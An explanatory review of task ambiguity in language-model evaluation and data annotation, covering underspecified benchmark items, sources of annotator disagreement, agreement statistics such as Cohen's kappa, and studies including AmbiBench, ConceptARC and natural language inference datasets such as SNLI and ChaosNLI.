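# Task Ambiguity in Language-Model Evaluation and Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Resolving It

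## What task ambiguity is and why written tasks have gaps

Task ambiguity occurs when the given instructions and examples fit more than one task. It matters for language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because researchers mostly evaluate them by giving them tasks in ordinary language and scoring the answers. If the wording fits two tasks, a model can do one of them well and still be marked wrong because the test's author meant the other. People who label data face the same problem, and much of the research on it comes from crowdsourcing, where companies and laboratories pay people online small sums to label pictures or text.

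### How a benchmark is made

A benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The task writer (called a "requester" on crowdsourcing platforms) is the person or team who decides what to test and what counts as correct. Task writers usually start with something abstract, such as mathematical reasoning, and choose a concrete activity to stand in for it, such as solving school word problems. They write instructions and collect items, which annotators (usually people, sometimes models) label by following written guidelines. Several annotators may label each item, and the task writer merges their labels into one, often by majority vote. The result is the gold label, the single answer that the benchmark treats as correct. A model's score is the share of its answers that match the gold labels.

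The task writer, the annotators and the model all read the same words, and each fills in whatever the words leave open. If they fill it in differently, the score drops as much as it would if the model lacked the skill. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match, which gives no credit for a second defensible answer. Coding benchmarks have a similar problem, since an automatic test can require a detail that is missing from the task text.

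### Ambiguity, vagueness and the valid response set

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes task ambiguity from input ambiguity. As an example of task ambiguity, suppose a task writer asks annotators to mark hotel reviews as positive or negative, and one review praises the hotel but complains at length about the booking website. The review is clear, but "positive" could refer to the hotel or to the customer's whole experience, and those are two different tasks. With input ambiguity, the task is clear but the input lacks the information needed to do it. The paper gives the example of working out whom "her" refers to in the sentence "the nurse handed the doctor her phone".

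A task is vague when it doesn't specify where a category begins or ends. Annotators asked to mark rude comments may agree about what rudeness is and still disagree about "that was a lazy question", because the guidelines set no threshold. A task is underspecified when it lacks information needed to tell an acceptable answer from an unacceptable one, whether because of ambiguity, vagueness or omission.

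*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two raters can disagree without either making a mistake. Raters must decide whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is "derogatory toward a person or a group of people". An American rater may take the word as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, and answer no. A Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. The paper defines the valid response set as all the answers that are correct under at least one reasonable reading of the task, so here the set contains both yes and no. A gold label records only one of them, so the benchmark will mark a defensible answer wrong whichever label the raters' vote produces. Scoring against the whole set avoids this.

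Adding a few words, such as "to a Dutch reader", would resolve the ambiguity but also change what the benchmark measures, so the task writer has to decide whether they want that measurement. Task writers also cannot simply discard ambiguous items. Guerdan and colleagues point out that many people regard judgements about safety and harm as inherently subjective, and a test of those judgements that excluded every disputed case would cover only the easy ones.

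The Cheesehead instruction seems clear until someone applies it to the Cheesehead sentence. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) argues more generally that ambiguity comes from the interaction between guidelines and particular items, and that an ambiguous item is a corner case of the guidelines. Proofreading the instructions alone therefore tends to miss the ambiguity.

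### Why task writers leave gaps

People leave things out because it works in conversation. Huang (2025), in *Who won the last elections?*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, draws on linguistics to explain that speakers share a setting and much background knowledge, so spelling everything out would take effort for no gain. For example, the question "When did we become a unified country?" is clear between two Italians. When Huang put it to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model answered as if "we" meant the United States. Benchmark items similarly reach their readers without the shared context that would make their meaning clear.

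Task writers on crowdsourcing platforms also leave gaps for more ordinary reasons. Pradhan and colleagues mention haste, unnoticed assumptions, ignorance of the subject, and the belief that a task is too obvious to need explaining. Sometimes the writer has not yet decided what they want. Pradhan and colleagues compare this to searching for information, where people's idea of what they are looking for often changes as they look. More careful drafting cannot help much until the writer has decided.

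Even a careful writer who knows what they want cannot foresee every item. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied developers who write prompts, the standing instructions for an application built on a language model, and used a travel adviser as an example. A reminder about visas matters only for trips abroad. A ban on dangerous suggestions is important, but outputs rarely include them, so a developer who reads only a handful of outputs will probably never see the need for the ban. It is hard to tell from the text whether the suggested sights are close together.

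Yang and colleagues then measured how well models handle such omissions. They assembled 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, wrote prompts that each stated only some of them, and checked the outputs against both the stated and the unstated ones. On average, models did 22.6% worse on a requirement when the prompt omitted it. In 41.1% of cases, a model still met the omitted requirement at least 98% of the time, but this dropped to 22.9% for conditional requirements like the visa reminder. Updates could also make a model less likely to meet an unstated requirement. One new version of GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text when the prompt didn't ask for it. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest of them met unstated requirements most often, so current models presumably do better. Stating every requirement can also hurt, since performance fell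 by up to 19% as more requirements were added to the prompt.

Gaps also arise when a benchmark uses text that was not written for it. Among the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing material. Converting existing material into questions automatically adds further ambiguity. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) audited two sets of picture questions that require encyclopedic knowledge, and classed 59% of the questions in one (E-VQA) and 47% in the other (InfoSeek) as ambiguous. The main causes were question templates and software that dropped qualifiers when turning database entries into questions. For example, "How big can this plant become?" has one gold answer, but the question doesn't specify whether that answer is a height or a diameter.

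### Why annotators disagree

Disagreement between annotators is the usual sign of a gap, but it has other causes too, and they call for different remedies.

Carelessness is the simplest cause of disagreement between annotators. They get tired, or hurry to earn more. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Clearer instructions do little to prevent these slips, but taking a majority vote helps a lot if they are infrequent and independent, because few annotators will then slip on the same item.

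An annotator may also lack the skill to find an answer that an expert would know, in which case guidance or hiring an expert helps somewhat. If the instructions are unclear, even an expert would not know what to do, and this is the cause that better wording can remove. Voting is a poor substitute for better wording because, as Pradhan and colleagues observe, it finds the majority's interpretation, which may not be the one the task writer wanted.

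The remaining disagreements reflect real differences of view. Xu and Jurgens report that members of a community label gang-related language differently from academic annotators, and that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more strongly than geographic or cultural background. Instructions can specify whose standard to apply, but annotators may still disagree with it. If the goal is to learn what people think, imposing a standard removes the information the study was meant to collect.

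Other researchers classify the sources of disagreement differently. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which covers toxic online comments, also includes faults in the comment itself and "true" randomness. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, add the effect of the form that annotators fill in. A rater who thinks both yes and no are reasonable but may tick only one box has to choose, so two raters with identical opinions can give different answers.

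How much disagreement better instructions could remove depends on what causes it. *Different Tastes of Entities* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) counts the causes by hand in data where annotators mark names in text as persons, places, organisations or "miscellaneous". In 200 English disagreements between the original labels and a later correction, 80% came from changes in the guidelines, 10.5% from annotator error and 9.5% from ambiguous text. In 64 disagreements between two people who independently labelled Bavarian text, 67.2% came from error and only 17.2% from guideline differences.

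The English figure is weaker evidence for rewriting guidelines than it seems. The correctors had deliberately changed the rules, for instance by always labelling national sports teams as organisations rather than places, so the figure mostly measures how much labels change when the rules change. The Bavarian figure has the opposite weakness. Peng and colleagues note that many of those "errors" would have been acceptable under some version of the English guidelines, such as the choice between place and organisation for a supermarket where someone is heading. Whether a label counts as a mistake or a gap in the guidelines therefore depends on which guidelines the assessor uses. The distinction was also hard to make, since two assessors who sorted the same 50 English cases by cause had a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.62.

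Still, sorting disagreements before trying to resolve them seems to help. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) measured ambiguity and disagreement separately in a first round of ratings, then chose for each item between adding context and having the raters deliberate. In the most uncertain tenth of cases, ambiguity fell by 21.4% and disagreement by 22.2% when raters judged how similar two words are. When they rated toxic comments, ambiguity fell by 25.7% and disagreement by 11.2%. In a simulation, giving every item the same treatment reduced one kind of uncertainty on average but increased the other.

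### What agreement measures

Task writers commonly check their labels by inter-annotator agreement, meaning how often annotators give the same label. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who label comments by tossing fair coins will agree on half. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Cohen's version calculates chance agreement by multiplying the two annotators' rates of saying yes, multiplying their rates of saying no, and adding the results. If two annotators label the same 100 comments, say yes to 50 each, and agree on 80, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix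 (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to understand through disagreement. In this example, the annotators disagree on 20% of comments where chance predicts 50%, which is 0.4 times as much, so kappa is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

The same 80% agreement can give a much lower kappa. If each annotator says yes to 90 out of 100 comments, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is about −0.11.

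A high kappa is evidence that the annotators read the task alike, but not that they read it as the task writer did. If every annotator of the hotel reviews judges the whole experience, but the task writer wanted only the hotel judged, kappa could be close to 1 and the labels would still describe the wrong thing. Biases that annotators share have the same effect, and Pradhan and colleagues warn that merging labels then amplifies the bias rather than cancelling it. Guerdan and colleagues (2024) describe an extreme case, a guideline under which a comment is derogatory if it contains a word from a fixed list. Annotators would hardly ever disagree, but their labels would be worthless if the list were bad.

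In measurement theory, agreement between annotators is evidence about reliability, while validity is whether the labels capture the intended concept. Annotation teams nonetheless treat agreement as their main measure of quality, according to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), and rarely check whether an annotator gives the same item the same label twice. The task writer can test more directly whether annotators understood the task as intended by labeling a sample and comparing the results, though this helps little if the writer hasn't decided what the task means.

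### How common the problem is

The best estimate for question answering comes from *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026). Its title is a real question from Natural Questions, a benchmark built from Google searches. The gold answer is Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City. The question doesn't specify the championship, the year or what "richest" means.

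Huang and colleagues used a small language model to sort 3,824 questions from four well-known benchmarks into fully specified and underspecified ones. The underspecified share ranged from 15.9% in TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, to 53.4% in FRAMES, whose questions take several steps to answer. They distinguish four kinds of underspecified question, using examples from other datasets. A question can lack a necessary part ("what's the capital?") or contain an unclear reference, such as "the Giants", which could mean the football team or the baseball team. It can also fail to specify how detailed the answer should be, or what standard to apply, as in a request for the "best" smartwatches.

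These shares are rough. The classifier agreed with existing labels on 71% of one test set and with expert-checked labels on 77% of another, so false positives alone could account for much of TriviaQA's 15.9%. It also flags questions that are factually wrong. One TriviaQA item treats "The Wedding March" and "Here Comes the Bride" as the same piece and gives Mendelssohn as the gold answer, but Wagner wrote the second, and the model answered Wagner.

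Both models that Huang and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored significantly lower on the underspecified questions in all four benchmarks. Those questions might also be harder, which could explain the lower scores. So the researchers showed each model the gold answers, had it rewrite the underspecified questions, and gave the rewritten versions to the other model. The scores below are F1, a measure of word overlap with the gold answer, before and after rewriting.

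| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% → 57.3% | 38.8% → 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% → 51.8% | 41.2% → 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% → 83.6% | 76.0% → 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% → 41.6% | 37.1% → 46.5% |

Seven of the eight scores rose, most of them by 9 to 20 points. Huang and colleagues are right to treat these gains as an upper bound, because a rewriter that knows the answer can make a question easier as well as clearer. They checked for the most obvious kind of hint, answer words appearing in the question, and found little overlap, but other hints remain possible. Except on TriviaQA, the models still got about half of the rewritten questions wrong, so the wording explains only part of the failures.

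Requests that people type to chatbots are even less specific. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets used to compare models and found that most were open-ended and many were also incomplete or subjective. Open-endedness becomes a problem only when someone has to decide which of two answers is better.

Bean and colleagues examined whether benchmarks as a whole, rather than their individual items, made clear what they were meant to measure. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the 445 benchmarks, which came from six leading conferences, and found that 78.2% defined what they measured. The reviewers judged 52.2% of those definitions widely agreed and 47.8% contested, with "harmlessness" a typical contested concept. Only about four in ten benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition of what they measured.

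A test item can be clear even when the concept behind it is contested. For example, an arithmetic problem can be clear while people argue over whether solving it amounts to reasoning. But when annotators must apply the concept themselves, such as by deciding whether a reply is harmless, the missing definition leaves a gap in the task. The reviewers had a mild form of this problem in their own work. Two reviewers independently coded each of 46 papers, and their average kappa was 0.524, using a variant that assumes all options are equally likely by chance.

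## AmbiBench: guessing which of two tasks was meant

In ordinary benchmarks, unclear questions are often also hard, so a low score could come from either the ambiguity or the difficulty. Tamkin and colleagues separated the two with AmbiBench, a set of tasks that are very easy for anyone who knows which task is meant.

The term "task ambiguity" comes from earlier work on few-shot learning, where a system learns a new task from a handful of examples. Finn, Xu and Levine (2018), in *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, pointed out that even a system with ideal background knowledge may not be able to tell from so few examples which task it faces. They tested this with photographs of celebrities. Each task was to recognise people who had two particular attributes, one of which might be wearing a hat. They then supplied example photographs of people who shared three attributes, so that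 three different pairs fitted equally well. A standard method always settled on one of the three pairs. Their own method, which produces several candidate classifiers, found 1.94 of the three on average, with about the same accuracy (87.8%, against 89.0% for the standard method).

A language model can also receive an instruction, which may settle the matter without any examples. AmbiBench tests both routes.

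### One sentence, two tasks

AmbiBench has six tasks. In each, the solver reads a sentence and answers X or Y based on one feature of the sentence. The six features form three pairs, and software fills in templates so that every sentence carries both features of a pair.

| Pair of features | Example sentence |
|---|---|
| Human or animal; indoor or outdoor place | The duck is in the canyon. |
| "He" or "she"; religious or secular leader | She is in the museum with the rabbi. |
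| Proper or common noun; negated or not | Christopher Nolan could not be in the house. |

Suppose a solver sees "The duck is in the canyon" with the label X and no useful instruction. X could mean that the subject is an animal or that the location is outdoors. A second example, "The student is in the laboratory" with the label Y, leaves both possibilities open, because a student is human and a laboratory is indoors. The label on "The hiker is in the meadow" would resolve the ambiguity, because that sentence pairs a human with an outdoor location. If the label is X, the task is to classify the location, and if it is Y, the task is to classify the subject.

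### How examples narrow down the task

When AmbiBench gives a long series of examples, the software picks the value of each feature independently and with even odds. The first example cannot separate the two tasks. Each later one settles the question if it matches the first on exactly one feature, and leaves it open if it matches on both or on neither. These two outcomes are equally likely, so the chance that the task is still open halves with every example after the first:

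P(still open after n examples) = (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹

This gives 1/2 after two examples, 1/4 after three, 1/16 after five, and about one in 524,000 after twenty.

A task writer who has both readings in mind can settle the task with two examples by making the second match the first on only one feature. A writer who hasn't noticed the other reading may leave the task ambiguous however many examples they give. If every animal in the examples is outdoors and every human is indoors, even a thousand examples won't show whether the task depends on the subject or the location.

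Tamkin and colleagues show how this could happen by accident. They asked a model to write commands that create storage space on Amazon's cloud service for a named person. Both examples in the prompt happened to use a Japanese name and a data centre region in Japan. When the next name was not Japanese, the model sometimes kept the Japanese region and sometimes used a different one. It used a different region far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example that paired a non-Japanese name with the Japanese region made the model almost always use that region for other names of the same origin.

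The halving rule assumes that there are only two candidate tasks and that the solver knows both. AmbiBench's participants didn't know either of these things. Given only the duck sentence, they could also have taken X to mean "mentions a bird". *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a weaker result for many candidates, which is that adding text to a prompt does not, on average, increase the ambiguity about the task. A particular example is certain to help only under further conditions, such as fitting the leading candidate at least as well as it fits the other candidates.

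### With and without an instruction

One experiment tested whether solvers could use an instruction to choose between the tasks. Each prompt contained two labelled sentences with linked features, like the duck and the student above. The solver then had to label a third sentence that broke the link. Half of the prompts had an informative instruction, such as to output X if the sentence contains a proper noun and Y otherwise. In the other half, "[category withheld]" replaced the feature. Each model answered 720 prompts of each type.

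When the feature is withheld, a solver can do no better than guess, and both people and many of the models scored about 50%. Some weaker models scored lower because they often answered with something other than X or Y.

With the informative instruction, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. OpenAI had trained both on human feedback, which includes model answers that people rated highly. Every other model did fairly badly, including models of similar size (about 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) without this training and smaller models with it, so neither size nor human feedback alone was enough to do well.

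People scored 100% on the negation task even when nothing in the prompt identified negation as the relevant feature. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people find negation especially noticeable, whereas the models showed no such preference. The sample was small, with 51 people taking part without the informative instruction, eight or nine for each task. Still, eight people guessing at random would all be right only once in 256 tries. The preference is useful only when the task writer shares it, because a person who assumes that the label depends on "not" will be wrong whenever it depends on the proper noun.

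### With up to twenty examples

In the other experiment, the instruction never named the feature, so models and people had to work it out from examples. They labelled a series of up to twenty sentences, seeing the right answer after each one. Each model completed 720 series. Ninety-six people completed one series each, with 16 people assigned to each feature.

The comparison was a "Bayesian oracle", a simulated solver that guesses until the examples show which task was meant, then makes no mistakes. By the halving rule, it should label 75% of sentences correctly after two examples and about 97% after five. Despite the oracle's name, a solver that knows the two candidate tasks could do better, because it needs to guess only when they give different answers for the next sentence, which happens half the time. It would already be right 75% of the time after one example.

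All the models fell well short of even this oracle. The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the people, who were about level with two plain models, Jurassic-1 Jumbo and OpenAI's curie. In the published version, Tamkin and colleagues report that T0++ and Flan-T5, two models trained on large collections of written instructions, did worse. Larger models were not consistently better either. The plain curie model beat the much larger plain davinci. Training on human feedback made curie worse but davinci much better.

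Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the best result superhuman, because the participants were one sample of online workers and may have got tired or distracted. I would add that the setup was also strange to them. In pilot runs, some people gave up in confusion until the researchers added a note that the pattern might become clearer with time.

A model could also do the task well without being able to name it. The researchers showed the two best models twenty examples, then asked what the withheld category was. The models were sometimes right about religious leaders and proper nouns, but struggled with the other four features. Asking a model how it has understood a task is therefore not a reliable check, at least for models of that generation.

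### Training on ambiguous prompts

Training on human feedback surprisingly helped models use the examples, though OpenAI had described it as a way to make models follow instructions. Tamkin and colleagues guessed that some of the training data combined unclear instructions with examples, so a model had to use the examples to work out what the instruction meant. They couldn't inspect the data, so they tested the idea by training the plain davinci model themselves.

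They trained the model on 272 prompts from four of the six tasks, with 4 to 20 labelled sentences in each prompt, then tested it on the remaining pair of features, repeating this for each of the three pairs. The trained model matched text-davinci-002 in every case, and appeared to beat it over the first eight examples. A control model trained on the same kinds of sentences, but with only one feature varying in each prompt, did not improve at all. If every sentence in a prompt is set indoors, for instance, the place cannot explain the labels, so the model has no second explanation to rule out.

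The control makes it unlikely that the gain came from familiarity with the format or vocabulary. Practice at choosing between two explanations seems to have produced it. This supports the guess about OpenAI's data but cannot confirm it. The skill carried over only to new features in very similar sentences, again with two features and two letters. It is unclear whether 272 such prompts would help a model with a vague request from a real user.

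### How far the results reach

AmbiBench's simplicity makes its results easy to interpret but also limits them. Real instructions can fit any number of tasks, while AmbiBench considers only two, a limitation that Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. Its templates also keep the two features independent, whereas features in real text tend to occur together. Newer benchmarks use more realistic material. For example, *Ambig-DS* (2026) edits data-science assignments to make the prediction target or the scoring objective unclear.

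The comparison with people has another weakness. The researchers recruited a new participant for every prompt so that people, like the models, couldn't learn from one prompt to the next. This is fair to the models, but it measures people on a puzzle they have just met, without the equivalent of davinci's 272 practice prompts.

### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, which would probably do well on AmbiBench. More recent evidence comes from harder puzzles.

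In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models for both the rule and the answer to coloured-grid puzzles from a set called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, then by the number that encoded their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the intended answer was the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave a rule based on how often each colour occurred, but its answer was still correct.

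OpenAI's o3 produced the correct grid for 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than people (73%). But about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Checking only the grids would have missed these cases. Part of the gap between models and people may come from the format, since the models received the grids as numbers while people saw pictures, in which colours have no numerical order. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers.

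More test items per puzzle make it harder to succeed with the wrong rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,600 generated puzzles, each with three examples and ten test items. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model tested, solved at least one item in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Some of those failures may be mistakes in applying the right rule. The study tested only models with publicly available weights, so the strongest models of 2026 may well do better.

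Mondorf and colleagues checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or examples that left the rule ambiguous. A small model they trained from scratch on the corrected puzzles fully solved 2% of them with three examples each, and 58.3% with 24. The additional examples gave the model both more training data and more evidence about the rule, so the result doesn't separate the two effects. It does suggest that examples clear enough for a human reviewer may not be enough for a model.

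Models can also choose their own examples. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), 12 models tried to discover a hidden rule about words by proposing test cases. Models built for step-by-step reasoning generally did better, but none came close to the best possible play. Models that tried to disprove their guesses did consistently better than those that looked for confirmation. The duck example shows why this helps. Another animal outdoors would fit both readings, so a model would need to test a case that fits only one of them to rule either out.

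Examples can also contradict a clear instruction. Camassa and Shiller found in 2026 that if enough examples do this, models may stop following the instruction and copy the pattern in the examples instead. According to *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), which describes their work, standard capability benchmarks do not predict well which models will switch. A task writer who adds examples to clarify an instruction therefore needs to check that the examples follow it.

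## Natural language inference: one question read in several ways

In natural language inference, an annotator or model reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second, the hypothesis, follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Annotators often disagree about the answer. Any second reading of these questions is unintended, unlike the one Tamkin and colleagues deliberately built into AmbiBench.

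*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) quotes an early definition under which a hypothesis follows from a premise if a person reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". The definition doesn't specify how likely the hypothesis must be, how much background knowledge the reader may use, or whether the two sentences describe the same event.

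### One photo, one scene

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) tried to close that last gap. Their example pairs a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific with one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event, and neutral if they describe different events.

Neither assumption works as a general rule. If annotators never assume that two sentences describe the same event, only sweeping statements can contradict each other. If they always assume it, "I had a sandwich for lunch today" contradicts a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court, because the two sentences can't describe the same event.

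Bowman and colleagues avoided this problem by using photo captions. They showed online workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for three alternative captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is false because the same dogs cannot do both at once. The workers had a natural reason to treat both sentences as describing one scene, and no reason to compare unrelated events such as a court appointment and eating a sandwich. The resulting dataset, SNLI, has 570,152 pairs.

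Four more workers then labelled about a tenth of the pairs, which gave each of these five labels, including the writer's own. At least three labels matched for 98% of these pairs, and all five matched for 58.3%. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.70 overall but only 0.60 for the neutral label.

The instruction still left room for interpretation. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that a worker who reads about a dog in the grass has to assume that the photo shows no other dog. Workers also had to judge how certain a statement must be to count as "definitely" true, given the caption and their knowledge of the world. For example, one caption describes a woman wearing headphones on a bench, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five labels were entailment and two were neutral.

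Assuming that both sentences describe the same scene makes labels more consistent, but it can also make them wrong when people use the data for another purpose. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, studied fact-checking, where software compares a claim with sentences retrieved from Wikipedia. Those sentences may concern a different person or event. A model trained on five inference datasets found 92% of the real contradictions in their test, but only 16% of the pairs it called contradictions were real ones. For Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, given eight examples in the prompt, 37% of the pairs it called contradictions were real. These rates overstate the problem in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues drew the test from pairs that another model had already flagged as entailment or contradiction.

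### Collecting more labels

If carelessness caused the remaining disagreement, additional labels should cluster around one answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this with 100 pairs from each of five datasets. Fifty workers rated each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

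For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, the shape expected if ratings scatter around one true answer, and the other could combine several bell curves. For 20% of the pairs, a second curve carried more than a fifth of the weight, and where the two models differed, the model with several curves was usually better at predicting the ten ratings set aside. The raters of these pairs had split into two groups, for instance over whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. Most of the other pairs had one clear peak, so a single label still suits the majority.

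*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels per item. Its items include 1,514 from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, a similar dataset built from more varied text such as fiction and telephone conversations. To filter out careless workers, the researchers gave each one an entry test, then hid items with known answers among the real ones and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of them right.

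Two SNLI items show that five labels can fail to distinguish an item with a clear answer from one that divides people evenly. Both originally had three votes for entailment and two for neutral. For the one about the woman with headphones, 93 of the 100 new workers chose neutral. The other describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and its hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. On that item, the new workers split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral.

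The most common label changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Nie and colleagues had chosen items on which only three of the original five annotators agreed, so these rates don't apply to the full datasets. But the splits were stable, as a new group of 100 people who labelled a sample of 200 items from each set produced nearly the same distributions as the first group. On a distance scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the two groups were about 0.06 apart on the SNLI items, while the closest model was 0.22 from the human distribution. On the MNLI items, no model came closer to the human distribution than a baseline that gave each label a probability of one third.

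The models were also right about 90% of the time on the items people agreed on most, but only about 50% of the time on those they agreed on least. These models date from 2020 or earlier, but the benchmark's problem doesn't depend on their age. Once models get the clear items right, differences in their scores come mainly from items people disagree on.

A weakness of ChaosNLI is that its instructions didn't mention the photo. Workers judged a "statement" against a "context" without being told to assume that both described the same scene. Chen and colleagues checked 500 of its SNLI items and found that in about 47% it was unclear whether the two sentences referred to the same thing. They conclude that this explains part of the disagreement. This is plausible, but their statistics don't support it well, because by the measure they chose, raters distinguished contradiction from neutral better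 when the reference was unclear.

### Adding context

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people disagreed more when given more context. They had people judge the same comparisons as single words, as sentences, and with a full paragraph as the premise, and the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. In one case, raters agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but disagreed when the premise was a paragraph about boating on a particular canal. If people disagreed because each filled in a missing setting differently, supplying the setting should have reduced the variance. Longer texts are more tiring to read, however, which could account for some of the increase.

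*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, using the photos that SNLI's workers never saw. The same five annotators judged 225 SNLI items from the caption and later from the image. Disagreement fell for 63 items but rose for 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. The annotators were fairly confident even when they disagreed, averaging about 4.7 out of 6 on items that split three to two, compared with 5.4 on unanimous ones.

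The most common label differed between the caption and the photo for 51.1% of the items, though Riedler and colleagues had chosen items likely to change. So the caption had left out relevant information, but supplying it mostly replaced old disagreements with new ones.

### Ten reasons for disagreement

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined by hand 450 ChaosNLI items from MNLI and 60 more MNLI items that had no majority label. They identified ten reasons for disagreement and grouped them into three classes. The counts below are for the ChaosNLI items, some of which have more than one reason.

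| Class | Reason | What annotators had to decide | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Word meaning | Do "technological advances" include advances in electronics? | 124 |
| Sentences | Suggestion | If a village sells "some of the most authentic" papyrus, do other places sell it too? | 24 |
| Sentences | Presupposition | Does the question "What changed?" conflict with "Nothing changed"? | 12 |
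| Sentences | Probable inference | Does Sir James agree with a remark if he nods after it? | 165 |
| Sentences | Typos and fragments | What was the writer trying to say? | 22 |
| Guidelines | Shared reference | Do both sentences mean the same prime minister? | 75 |
| Guidelines | Time | Does the hypothesis apply before or after a product's release? | 12 |
| Guidelines | Questions as hypotheses | Can one question follow from another? | 15 |
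| Annotators | Small additions | Does an added "said the report" matter? | 51 |
| Annotators | Shared words | Does making something sound convincing mean finding it convincing? | 8 |

Better instructions could help with more than the roughly 20% of these reasons that are classed as concerning the guidelines, because that share depends on where the line between the classes falls. For example, whether a nod counts as agreement depends on the sentence, but also on how probable an inference must be, which the guidelines don't specify. A rule that a statement follows only if it must be true would settle many of the "probable inference" items and the "small additions". Together with the guideline reasons, these two categories make up about 63% of the total. The 63% is an upper bound on what better instructions could resolve, because annotators would still have to apply the rule to each case.

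Workers can agree on a label even when an item is unclear. Of the 100 ChaosNLI workers, 97 accepted the hypothesis with the added "said the report", although the premise doesn't mention a report. Jiang and de Marneffe found that at least 80 workers chose the same label for about 15% of the items with unclear reference. A task writer who looked only for disagreement would miss these unclear items.

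### Rewriting the ambiguous sentence

Some of the sentence problems are plain ambiguities that a rewrite can remove. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AmbiEnt, a benchmark built around such rewrites. Each of its 1,645 items has a set of labels instead of a single one. About 35% of the items are ambiguous, and each of these comes with one rewritten sentence per label.

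The researchers wrote or collected 142 items. A language model generated the rest, and the researchers kept those that a second model found uncertain. Two linguistics students then independently labelled each candidate and wrote the rewrites, and one of the researchers merged their work.

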